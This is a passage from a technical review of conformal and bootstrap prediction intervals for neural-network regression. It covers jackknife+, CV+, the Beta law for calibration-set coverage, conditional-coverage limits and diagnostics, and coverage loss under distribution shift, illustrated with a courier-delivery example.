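### CV+ and the cost for networks

CV+ applies the same idea to cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into K folds, often 10, and trains K networks, each with a different fold left out. Each case's residual comes from the network trained without that case, and the limits are the same quantiles as for the jackknife+. The guaranteed coverage is lower than for the jackknife+ by at most √(2/n), where n is the number of cases. For 1,000 cases, ten folds and a nominal 95% level, the exact bound is 88.2%, compared with 90% for the jackknife+.

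| Method | Training runs | Guaranteed coverage | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | about 1 − α |
| Full conformal | one per candidate and new input | 1 − α | about 1 − α, more if the model overfits |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | about 1 − α |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | 1 − α | above 1 − α |
| CV+ | K | slightly below 1 − 2α | 1 − α or slightly more |

The jackknife-minmax adds the residual quantile to the highest leave-one-out prediction and subtracts it from the lowest. This removes the factor of two, but Barber and colleagues found the intervals generally too wide.

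With the courier's 10,000 deliveries, the jackknife+ takes 69 days, like other leave-one-out methods, while ten-fold CV+ takes 100 minutes. In Barber and colleagues' tests with small networks and other models, the jackknife+ usually gave narrower intervals than ten-fold CV+, which usually gave narrower intervals than split conformal prediction. Split intervals ranged from about as narrow as the jackknife+ intervals to much wider. CV+ is therefore the most practical choice when data are scarce, ten training runs are feasible, and the user can accept the weaker guarantee.

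### An early comparison with the bootstrap

Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022) studied how much a network's design affects its intervals in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*. They tried 54 designs on ten data sets, varying the activation function and the number of layers and neurons. On an eleventh data set, rotated images of digits, they varied the design of a convolutional network. For every design, they built 95% intervals with split conformal prediction and with a bootstrap of 1,000 networks.

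Bootstrap coverage varied with the design, often significantly, and was frequently well above 95%. No design choice had a significant effect on the coverage of split conformal prediction in any data set. The design affected the width of both kinds of interval, which were usually narrower for networks that predicted better.

The bootstrap probably overcovers because it counts estimation error twice, as the pertinent interval does when it uses leave-one-out residuals. The formula adds the variance of the bootstrap predictions to a noise estimate taken from the networks' errors on cases missing from their resamples, and those errors already include estimation error. If the noise variance is 16 and estimation error due to sample and training run adds 9, the noise estimate is 25 and the formula gives 25 + 9 = 34. A nominal 95% interval would then cover 98%, even if averaging the networks did not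 improve the prediction at all. The excess depends on the size of the estimation error relative to the noise, so it varies with the network. These results therefore don't contradict the undercoverage of bootstraps that resample training residuals.

In a second experiment, Contarino and colleagues chose one design for each data set and compared more methods on ten test sets of 100 cases.

| Method | Networks trained | Range of average coverage over 11 data sets |
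|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 91.9% to 96.1% |
| Cross-conformal, 20 folds | 20 | 94.2% to 99.6% |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 93.9% to 96.3% |
| Bootstrap | 1,000 | 95.0% to 100% |

The 91.9% comes from the building energy-use data and is lower than sampling error alone would readily explain. Cross-conformal prediction, a close relative of CV+, produced narrower intervals than split conformal prediction on ten of the eleven data sets, including intervals 38% narrower on the energy data. Contarino and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise between performance and computing time.

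### Full conformal prediction from one training run

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, present a way to approximate full conformal prediction without retraining. They train the network once on all the data, then estimate how its weights would change if training included the new case with a candidate outcome y.

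The calculation uses the gradients g(x) and G from the delta method and the matrix A = G′G + λI from the Laplace approximation, with λ as the strength of the penalty on the weights. Define h = g(x)′A⁻¹g(x) and cᵢ = g(xᵢ)′A⁻¹g(x). After the approximate retraining, the residuals are

new case: (y − f̂(x))/(1 + h)

training case i: eᵢ − cᵢ(y − f̂(x))/(1 + h).

Suppose the network predicts 47 minutes, the candidate is 57 and h is 0.25. Adding the candidate moves the prediction 2 minutes towards it, so the candidate's residual falls from 10 to 8. For a training case with cᵢ = 0.05, a residual of 3 falls to 2.6.

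Both residuals are linear in y, so for each training case, at most two values of y make its absolute residual equal to the new one's. The analyst calculates these values, sorts them and reads off the interval, without testing a grid of candidates. For unusual inputs, h is large, so the new residual shrinks more, more candidates remain and the interval is wider. Tailor and colleagues also rescale the residuals to allow for how strongly each case affects its own prediction.

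Because the retraining is only approximate, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. The table shows coverage in percent at a 90% target, with the average interval width in brackets. The two methods with a calibration set used half of the training data for it.

| Data set | Cases | Split conformal | Conformalized quantile | Gauss–Newton | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 89.6 (2.55) | 89.9 (4.09) | 87.4 (1.59) | 88.7 (1.69) |
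| Boston house prices | 506 | 89.6 (10.6) | 90.1 (11.7) | 90.6 (9.2) | 91.2 (9.4) |
| Energy use of buildings | 768 | 89.4 (1.94) | 90.1 (4.67) | 88.3 (1.46) | 89.0 (1.50) |
| Bike rentals | 10,886 | 90.3 (131) | 89.8 (141) | 89.4 (99) | 89.8 (100) |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 89.8 (13.0) | 90.1 (13.5) | 87.5 (10.2) | 85.4 (9.4) |
| Facebook comments | 81,311 | 90.0 (16.4) | 90.2 (17.6) | 90.5 (18.4) | 97.5 (66.1) |

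The Gauss–Newton intervals are the narrowest of the conformal ones on five of the six data sets, but partly because their coverage is lower. On the protein data, their 95% version covers 93.0% with a width of 13.3. Interpolating between the two levels suggests that a width of about 11.6 would give 90% coverage, still narrower than split conformal prediction's 13.0.

Laplace intervals look almost as good as the conformal Gauss–Newton intervals at the 90% level on the smaller data sets. At the 99% level, the Laplace intervals covered between 94% and 99%, while the Gauss–Newton intervals covered between 98.2% and 99.4%. The Laplace intervals rely on a normal distribution in the tails, whereas the Gauss–Newton intervals use the residuals themselves.

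Conformalized quantile regression does much worse in these tests than in those by Romano and colleagues. Tailor and colleagues did not tune its quantile levels and reused training settings chosen for the other networks. At the 99% level, though, it had the narrowest intervals with correct coverage on the protein and Facebook data. Its intervals on the Facebook data had an average width of 31, compared with 153 for split conformal prediction.

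Tailor and colleagues also use h to improve split conformal prediction. They divide each calibration error by √(1 + h) at its input and multiply Q by the same factor at the new input. This keeps the coverage guarantee and requires no second network. At the 90% level, it narrowed the intervals on all six data sets, by 1% to 11%.

Another test used a larger network and 3,686 photographs of cats and dogs, where the task was to predict the corners of a box around the animal's face. With a 90% target, the Gauss–Newton regions had 94% coverage, compared with 92% for the split conformal regions, and about half the volume. All the methods overcovered, probably because each region combines four separate intervals with a cautious correction.

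For this network, the calculation covers only the last layer, because the time to invert A grows with the cube of the number of weights. The network for the protein data has about 5,700 weights, which is still manageable. Another common approximation to A gave mostly narrower intervals on the larger data sets, but those intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes.

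## Coverage on average and coverage for a given case

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets and inputs. The courier firm, however, calibrates once and uses the same Q for months, and each customer receives deliveries at only one address. A nominal 90% interval can satisfy its guarantee exactly and still cover only 85% of the firm's future deliveries, or about half of those to the mountain villages.

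### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Once the firm has trained its network and calculated Q, coverage over future deliveries is a fixed number that the firm does not know. Let F(t) be the probability that the absolute error on a new delivery is at most t minutes. Coverage is then F(Q). If the calibration and new cases are independent draws from one continuous distribution, three steps give the distribution of this number over possible calibration sets:

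1. Replace each calibration error e by F(e). Whatever the shape of F, the results behave like n independent random numbers distributed evenly between 0 and 1.
2. F preserves the order of the errors, and Q is the k-th smallest error, so F(Q) is the k-th smallest of these n numbers.
3. The k-th smallest number is at most c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most c. Each one is with probability c, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

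Therefore

P(coverage ≤ c) = Σ (n choose j) cʲ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

This is the distribution function of the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean, k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage from the rank argument, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, trace the result to Vovk's work of 2012 and cite a recent extension from independent to exchangeable data. The distribution depends only on n and k, so it is the same however accurate the network is.

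The firm that held back 19 deliveries used the 18th smallest error, so its coverage is a draw from Beta(18, 2). The mean is 90%, but the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and there is an 8% chance that coverage is below 80%. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many calibration cases.

| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% of calibration sets give less than |
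|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Beta(28, 3) | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 80.5% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1000) | 90.0% | 0.3 points | 89.5% |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that with 100 calibration cases, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about one in ten gives less than 86%. The firm can't tell from the calibration errors whether its set gives low coverage, because the interval contains exactly 91 of the 100 calibration outcomes whichever set it has.

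The Beta law holds only for split conformal prediction. Bian and Barber showed that CV+ also has a training-conditional guarantee, but that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ cannot have one without further assumptions.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

In December 2025, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues proposed replacing the guarantee on average coverage with one on the coverage of the single interval rule that the user will deploy. The user chooses a minimum coverage c and a confidence level 1 − δ, and the method ensures that

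P(coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets. The interval is still f̂(x) ± an error from the sorted list. Only the rank changes, to the smallest m for which a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) variable falls below c with probability at most δ. (The equation printed in the paper sets this probability to 1 − δ, which contradicts the paper's own definition of the guarantee and is presumably a slip.)

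With 100 calibration cases, a minimum of 90% and 95% confidence, m is 96 instead of 91. The probability of coverage below 90% is 2.4% at rank 96 and 5.8% at rank 95. Average coverage rises to 96/101, or 95%, so the firm pays for the guarantee with wider intervals. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show the widening only in plots, but it is easy to estimate for normally distributed errors:

| Calibration cases | Ordinary rank | Rank for 90% minimum with 95% confidence | Average coverage | Extra width |
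|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 30 | 96.8% | about 29% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% | about 19% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% | about 5% |

The interval widens more when the errors have fatter tails, because the largest errors are then further apart. The firm also needs at least 29 calibration cases to get a finite interval with this guarantee, compared with 9 for an ordinary 90% interval.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become too wide to be informative, and suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence level. With a minimum of 85% and 95% confidence, the firm with 100 cases needs rank 92, which widens a normal-error interval by only 3%. If the firm keeps the 90% minimum but accepts 80% confidence, it needs rank 94, and the interval widens by about 10%. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, applies the same calculation to classifiers and calibrates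 each class separately.

Calibration sets can be small even when the full data set is large, because users often want separate intervals for separate regions. An aircraft designer may have thousands of simulated load cases but few for one part of the wing. If the courier calibrates separately for 20 districts with 100 cases each, about nine will have coverage below 90%, and the worst will probably have about 84%.

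### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

More calibration data removes the variation between calibration sets but doesn't correct low coverage for a customer whose address is harder to predict than average. An ideal method would guarantee conditional coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, for every distribution of the data. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that if a method has this guarantee with a finite number of cases, then for any distribution its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability on its own. With a continuous input, such as distance, that means almost every input, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Barber and colleagues restate the result in their paper on conditional inference.

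The reason is that the data can't rule out strange behaviour in a region too small to have been sampled. Suppose the firm has 10,000 records, and a delivery has a one in ten million chance of falling in some region around one address. The chance that at least one of the records lies there is about 0.1%. Imagine a second world that is identical except that delivery times in this region are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 minutes. The guarantee applies in that world too, so the intervals there must cover at least 900 of the 1,000 minutes on average. But unless a record falls in the region, the records have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the intervals the method builds from them. The intervals in the real world must therefore also average at least 899 minutes. Repeating the argument with a range of a million minutes, then a billion, shows that no finite length is enough.

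The argument fails if the user assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the input, because that assumption rules out the second world. Several methods approach conditional coverage in large samples under such assumptions. The argument also fails when inputs repeat. For example, a firm that serves 20 fixed routes and records only the route can calibrate each route separately.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement: 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share s of all cases. Raising the overall coverage level to 1 − αs achieves this. With s = 0.1 and α = 0.1, at most 1% of all outcomes then fall outside their intervals, and even if they all belong to one group containing a tenth of the cases, that group still has 90% coverage. With normal errors, going from 90% to 99% widens the intervals by 57%. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions,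 no method can do much better for all such groups at once. A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited number of groups that the user names in advance.

### Where a constant width fails

The courier's uniform interval covered 99% of city deliveries and 54% of mountain ones because the noise differed between the two. Estimation error also makes coverage uneven, even where the noise is constant. Suppose Q is 7 minutes and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes everywhere. Where the network predicts the mean exactly, coverage is 92%. At a new housing estate with few past deliveries, the prediction is 8 minutes too low, and coverage is 40%. The estate contributes so few deliveries that its large errors hardly affect Q.

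Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, prove that as the training and calibration sets grow, the coverage of a constant-width interval at each input settles at a fixed value. They assume that the fitted model settles on some function μ̃, which may differ from the true mean μ, and that the error distribution is regular enough. With q for the limit of Q, the value is

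η(x) = P(|μ(x) + ε − μ̃(x)| ≤ q, given x).

This equals 1 − α everywhere only if the total error has the same 1 − α quantile everywhere. For the villages, η(x) stays at 54% no matter how many deliveries the firm records.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this kind in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. The outcome has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x| + x², where x is the first of eight inputs and lies between −1 and 1. A constant interval with 90% coverage overall has a half-width of about 2.4. It covers nearly all outcomes at x = 0 but only 66% at x = −1 or x = 1. The absolute difference between coverage at a given input and 90% averaged 9.8 percentage points over all inputs.

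### Scaling the width by the networks' disagreement

One remedy is to scale the calibration errors, as Romano and colleagues did, by an estimate u(x) of the uncertainty at each input, often the standard deviation of a deep ensemble's predictions. If that standard deviation is four times as large for the estate as for a familiar address, the estate's interval is four times as wide. The marginal guarantee holds even if u(x) is a poor estimate.

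Conditional coverage does depend on the quality of u(x), and an ensemble's disagreement measures only part of the error. In the mountain villages the problem is noise, which disagreement doesn't measure. Suppose that the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 minute in the city and 1.5 in the villages. The scaled 90% intervals are then ± 8.5 minutes in the city and ± 12.7 in the villages, with coverage of 97% and 64%. Coverage in the villages is up from 54%, but reaching 90% there would require ± 23 minutes. Adding an estimate of the noise variance to the ensemble variance before taking the square root would scale the errors better.

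Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, tested scaling on an emulator of nuclear fusion experiments. The emulator is a diffusion model that takes an X-ray image of an imploding fuel capsule and infers the settings that produced it. It gives a different answer on each run, so the spread of 30 answers can serve as u(x). With 1,315 calibration cases and as many test cases, the scaled 90% intervals for one asymmetry in the energy driving the implosion had a median width of 0.144 and covered 90.5%. The constant-width intervals were 0.152 wide and covered 89.8%. The two methods differed more on individual cases than the median width shows, since a quarter of the scaled intervals were narrower than 0.119 and a quarter were wider than 0.174.

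For models that always return the same answer for a given input, Lei-Cramer and colleagues propose computing u(x) from the outcomes of the 30 most similar training cases. Using the spread of those outcomes gave a median interval width of 0.152 with 88.4% coverage when the prediction averaged 30 model runs, and a median width of 0.179 when it averaged three. The method works without an ensemble, but here it improved little on constant-width intervals.

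### Calibrating by group

If the firm knows in advance which groups matter, it can calculate a separate Q for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so the guarantee holds separately for city and mountain deliveries, with intervals of about ± 6.6 and ± 23 minutes. But the firm has to divide its calibration set between the groups. If 200 of 1,000 cases are mountain deliveries, coverage for that group has a standard deviation of 2.1 points under the Beta law.

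Coverage can also vary within a group. The average over all villages can hide low coverage in a village with a dangerous road, just as the average over all addresses hid low coverage in the villages.

*A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) compares groupwise calibration with ensemble scaling. Its 16 networks predict the radiation dose, in grays (Gy), at every point of a head-and-neck cancer patient's treatment plan. Points within one patient are not exchangeable with points in another, so each patient contributes one score, the 90th percentile of the absolute errors over all points. The intervals contain the dose at 90% or more of a new patient's points with probability at least 90%. The researchers calibrated on 50 patients and tested on another 50, over 25 random splits. The table gives the median interval width in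 Gy.

| Method | Target volume | Organs at risk | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Groupwise calibration | 8.6 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Ensemble scaling | 8.6 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 8.1 | 14.6 | 12.6 |

All four methods had patient-level coverage close to 90%. In the target volume, the constant interval was far too wide, containing the dose at 99% of points, and groupwise calibration and scaling each halved the width. In the rest of the body, the constant interval covered a smaller share of points than elsewhere, so groupwise calibration had to widen it. Only scaling could narrow the intervals there, because the errors vary a lot from point to point.

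Scaling instead widened the intervals when Brodeur and colleagues required them to contain the dose at every point of the patient. The score is then the largest scaled error anywhere in the body. The median width rose from 56 Gy to the full permitted range of 80 Gy in organs at risk, and from 44 to 69 Gy in the rest of the body. A likely cause is points where all 16 networks predict nearly the same wrong dose. Dividing the error by the tiny spread in their predictions gives a very large score, and one such point per patient is enough to raise Q for every other point.

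### Scores that include estimation uncertainty

Conformalized quantile regression adapts to noise but not directly to estimation error. The two quantiles at the new housing estate may be badly wrong, and nothing in the method widens the interval there. CREDO, which Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026), in *CREDO*, published in March 2026, widens the quantile limits before calibrating them:

1. Fit a Bayesian quantile network and draw many sets of weights from its approximate posterior. Each draw gives a lower and an upper limit at x.
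2. Take a low quantile of the lower limits, such as the 5% quantile, and a high quantile of the upper limits, such as the 95% quantile. Together they form an envelope.
3. Calculate how far each calibration outcome lies outside its envelope, as in conformalized quantile regression, and widen or narrow every envelope by the resulting Q.

At a familiar address, the draws might average 40 to 54 minutes and the envelope might be 39 to 55. At the estate, the draws average 38 to 58, but they disagree so much that the envelope is 32 to 66. If Q is −1, the final intervals are 40 to 54 and 33 to 65. Cabezas and colleagues split the width of a final interval into three parts. For the estate, 20 minutes come from the average width of the draws, 14 from their disagreement and −2 from calibration. More deliveries to the estate would probably reduce the disagreement and so narrow the interval.

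A second version of CREDO also makes the envelope depend on the distance from x to its nearest training cases. It discards fewer extreme draws where training data are sparse, in case the posterior is overconfident there.

The experiments used 12 public data sets, a 90% target and 30 random splits. All the methods covered about 90% overall. Cabezas and colleagues also examined sparse regions by selecting the 5% of test inputs with the lowest local density. The table shows coverage among these outliers for the basic version of CREDO and two competitors, one of which adds an ensemble's disagreement to the quantile score.

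| Data set | Cases | CREDO | Conformalized quantile | Conformalized quantile with ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| Star (school results) | 2,161 | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| Wine ratings | 4,898 | 91% | 82% | 84% |
| Electric power system | 10,000 | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 90% | 89% | 89% |
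| Wave energy | 54,000 | 86% | 85% | 85% |

CREDO gained most on the smaller data sets, where estimation error should be largest, and little or nothing on some of the others. Some of the gain may come from its Bayesian neural network, since all its competitors used boosted decision trees, whose predictions tend to go flat outside the range of the training data. The ensemble version is a better guide to the effect of modelling estimation error because it shares its trees with the plain version. It recovered 6 points on the school data, 2 on the wine data and none on the superconductivity data.

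Cabezas and colleagues prove that CREDO's conditional coverage converges to the nominal level, but only if the Bayesian model is correct and its posterior concentrates on the truth. The marginal guarantee holds without either assumption.

### Modelling the error or guaranteeing the average

Politis, Wu and their co-authors build intervals, including the pertinent interval, to reproduce the estimation error at the given input. Wu and Politis also state the coverage of their grid-calibrated interval for each input. From this point of view, the conformal guarantee isn't what the customer at the new estate asked for, because Q allows only for the average error over all addresses.

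Those who prefer conformal prediction reply that a modelled error is only as reliable as the model. Brodeur and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates "do not, by themselves, constitute a guarantee on prediction errors". The impossibility result strengthens their case, because any claim of coverage at every input requires assumptions about the data. These assumptions are strong for networks, and Wu's pertinent intervals still undercovered in most of the simulated settings.

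Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes, as before, and the estimation error at housing estates like this one has a standard deviation of 8. The constant conformal interval of ± 7 minutes then covers 57% of deliveries there. A bootstrap that captured all of the estimation error would give ± 14.7 minutes and 90% coverage, and one that captured only half its variance would give ± 11.4 minutes and 80%. At the estate, even a mediocre model of the estimation error therefore gives much better coverage than none. But if the same bootstrap also relied on training residuals that were too small, its intervals would be too narrow at every address, and the procedure has no step that would correct them.

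Ensemble scaling and CREDO combine the two approaches. The spread of a bootstrap or an ensemble determines how the width varies between inputs, and held-out errors determine the overall level. Average coverage is right even if the model of the error is bad, and if the model is good, coverage is also close to nominal at most inputs. The firm has to set aside some training data for calibration and train the extra networks. If it can spare only a few dozen cases, the conformal correction is itself unreliable because of the Beta law, which strengthens the argument for relying on a model.

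### Checking coverage on a test set

Coverage can be checked directly by counting how many of m fresh outcomes fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is c, the measured share has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/m). At 90% coverage, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 test cases, 0.9 for 1,000 and 0.3 for 10,000.

Because coverage is usually near 100%, where the normal approximation is poor, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower end of the 95% interval is the coverage that would give a 2.5% chance of at least as many outcomes falling inside as were observed, and the upper end is the coverage that would give a 2.5% chance of at most that many. If 88 of 100 outcomes fall inside, the interval for coverage runs from 80% to 94%, so the firm has learned little about whether its 90% prediction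 interval works. If 880 of 1,000 do, it runs from 86% to just under 90%, which is borderline evidence of undercoverage.

A published coverage figure varies because both the calibration set and the test set are random. In the radiotherapy study, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points for calibration on 50 patients, and testing on another 50 raises the total to 5.9. The measured coverages had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points across splits, so a single split with 82% coverage would not have been a reason to doubt the method.

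The test cases must also be separate from the calibration cases. Zwart recommends that users fix the interval rule before evaluating it on an audit set that was not used to choose it. The exact binomial calculation applies to one rule and to quantities chosen beforehand. If the firm tries six rules on the audit set and keeps the one with the best coverage, its measured coverage is biased.

### Testing coverage across inputs

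Conditional coverage is harder to check because inputs rarely repeat. The traditional method divides the test cases into groups and averages the absolute gaps between each group's coverage and the target. Suppose 1,000 test cases fall into 50 groups of 20. Even if coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, the measured gaps average about 5 points from sampling error alone. Larger groups reduce this error but can hide real differences in coverage within each group.

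Two diagnostics from 2026 check conditional coverage with a classifier. They label each test case 1 if its interval contained the outcome and 0 if not, then train the classifier to predict this label from x. If conditional coverage is 90% everywhere, x does not help predict the label, so no classifier can do better on new cases than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage.

Braun and colleagues measure how much better the classifier does. In the version they recommend, the classifier only has to decide whether coverage at x is above or below the target. Each case on the "above" side contributes its label minus 0.9, and each case on the "below" side contributes 0.9 minus its label. For the courier's constant interval, a classifier that put the city above and the villages below would give

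0.8 × (0.99 − 0.90) + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.54) = 0.144.

This is the average distance between conditional coverage and the target, 14.4 percentage points. Half of it comes from overcoverage in the city and half from undercoverage in the villages. A classifier that puts some inputs on the wrong side of the target gives a lower figure, so the diagnostic never overstates the problem, apart from sampling error. With cross-validation, the classifier applied to each case is trained without that case.

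In the simulation with eight inputs, Braun and colleagues used 1,500 test cases to compare the constant intervals with ideal ones that had exactly 90% coverage at every input. Their diagnostic estimated an average deviation of 9.1 points for the constant intervals, close to the true value of 9.8, and −0.5 points for the ideal ones. Grouping the inputs by clustering gave 1.6 points for the constant intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones, so it barely detected the failure. Another established method searches for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage. It found slices with 74% coverage for the constant intervals and 79% for the ideal ones, wrongly indicating that the ideal intervals undercovered.

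The result depends on the classifier. On eight real data sets, the cluster-based classifier found on average 34% of the largest deviation that any classifier detected. Boosted decision trees found 69% on average and took a few seconds per 1,000 cases.

Zhou and colleagues instead have the classifier estimate the coverage probability at each x, and use the average absolute difference between these estimates and the target as an index. The estimates show where the intervals fail, but errors in them add to the average, so the index can be above zero even for ideal intervals. It works better for comparing methods than as an absolute measure. In four simulated settings, they ranked nine interval methods by the index and by true conditional coverage, and the two rankings had weighted correlations between 0.78 and 0.90.

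Both diagnostics can detect only patterns that a classifier can learn from the available test cases. They would easily find the courier's villages, and the housing estate if it had enough deliveries, but they would miss a single address with two deliveries a year. A firm that finds a group with poor coverage this way can calibrate it separately, but it needs new calibration and test cases because it used the old ones to choose the group.

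## When new data differ from the calibration data

Coverage measured on a test set applies to future deliveries only if they resemble the ones in that set. The conformal guarantee has the same limit because it relies on exchangeability. If new errors tend to be larger than the calibration errors, the intervals will miss the true value more often than stated.

### What happens when errors double

Suppose the courier firm calibrates its 90% interval in summer and all its errors double in winter. The 19 calibration errors gave Q = 8.3 minutes. A winter error stays within 8.3 minutes only if the corresponding summer error was at most 4.15 minutes, which is true of 12 of the 19. Coverage therefore falls to about 63%.

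For normal errors with mean zero, Ramos and colleagues give an exact formula. If the standard deviation of the errors grows by a factor r after calibration, an interval that used to have coverage u now has coverage

2Φ(z/r) − 1, with z = Φ⁻¹((1 + u)/2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With r = 2, coverage falls from 90% to 59%, from 95% to 67% and from 99% to 80%. Even a 10% increase in the errors lowers 90% coverage to 86.5%. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only estimates the summer errors more precisely.

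Prediction errors can double even if the noise stays the same, because the network's estimation error can grow after calibration. The calibration errors include only the estimation error present at that time. Suppose road closures add 8 minutes to every trip, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 4 minutes. The network's predictions become 8 minutes too low on average, and the root mean square error rises from 4 minutes to 8.9. An interval of ± 6.6 minutes, which covered 90% of trips before the closures, covers 36% after them.

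### Three ways exchangeability fails

In a covariate shift, the new inputs come from another population, but the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. Suppose the share of parcels going to mountain villages rises from one fifth to three fifths. The uniform interval of ± 10.3 minutes still covers 99% of city deliveries and 54% of mountain ones, but overall coverage drops from 90% to

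0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.72.

The road closures change the relation between input and outcome. The addresses look the same as before, so the firm can't detect the change by monitoring the inputs. It has to compare predictions with actual delivery times.

Dependence over time can make misses come in runs, even if no distribution changes and average coverage is right. Ramos and colleagues analyse errors that follow a simple autoregressive process, in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise. Suppose the correlation between consecutive days is 0.8 and a fixed upper limit covers 90% of days overall. After a day 1.5 standard deviations above average, the limit has only a 55% chance of covering the next day. After a day half a standard deviation below average, the chance is nearly 100%.

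Dependence also reduces the information in a calibration set. Suppose 1,000 calibration deliveries come from 50 independent days, 20 per day, and take the extreme case where all errors on a given day are the same. The Beta law for coverage then applies with a sample size of 50 instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets rises from 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points.

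Average coverage also falls if related cases end up in both the training and the calibration data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from repeated sensor readings. When they split the data by engine, 95% split conformal intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they split by individual reading, coverage fell to 90%, because the model had trained on the engines in the calibration set and predicted their remaining life unusually well.

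### Kidney-disease models at another hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, May 2026) shows how far coverage can fall. Eniolade trained five classifiers on records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the 400 patients had chronic kidney disease. The classifiers were not neural networks, and their conformal outputs were sets of labels ("disease", "no disease", both or neither) rather than numerical intervals. The study therefore illustrates the failed assumption, but not how prediction intervals behave.

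With a 90% target, coverage on 61 test patients from the same hospital ranged from 80% to 98% across the five models. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, it ranged from 21% to 25%.

The Boston data differed from the Indian data in several ways. Only 23.7% of the Boston patients had the disease. Their records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. The Boston labels also came from a formula for kidney function instead of a recorded diagnosis. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label. Its coverage was 23.7%, the same as the share of patients with the disease, so it probably labelled everyone as ill.

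Logistic regression was also the model with 80% coverage at the original hospital. Eniolade attributes this to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the conformal guarantee doesn't require accurate probabilities. Chance is a more likely explanation, because with 60 calibration and 61 test patients the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

### Neural-network regression under shift

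Lawal and colleagues tested nominal 95% prediction intervals from neural networks and other models on seven engineering data sets. In the moderate shift, the new cases came mostly from one end of a variable's range, such as hot days at a power plant, but still overlapped with the training data. In the hard shift, five data sets required extrapolation, for example from concrete up to 28 days old to older concrete. In the other two, the relation between input and outcome changed. One had a new engine fault, and the other had an air-quality sensor that was calibrated before December and then used through the winter. The table shows average coverage in percent.

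| Method | No shift | Moderate shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 65 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 96 | 90 | 54 |
| Quantile network | 90 | 85 | 46 |
| Split conformal, decision trees | 96 | 89 | 48 |
| Conformalized quantile regression, decision trees | 96 | 91 | 56 |

The conformal methods used decision trees or Gaussian processes, so the study doesn't show how a conformally calibrated network would have performed. Trees extrapolate especially poorly because they predict a constant beyond the training range. For buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre. The ensemble predicted 24.5, and the actual average was 25.4.

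The ensemble's intervals widened where its errors were larger, but by much too little. Under the hard shift, the median rank correlation between width and error across the data sets was 0.65. Extrapolation was the main problem. Across the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation data sets and 81% on the other two.

On the air-quality data, the ensemble's monthly coverage was between 77% and 84% from December to March. The methods that were checked month by month had covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from before December, so a test on those earlier months would not have revealed the problem.

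### Weighting calibration cases by a likelihood ratio

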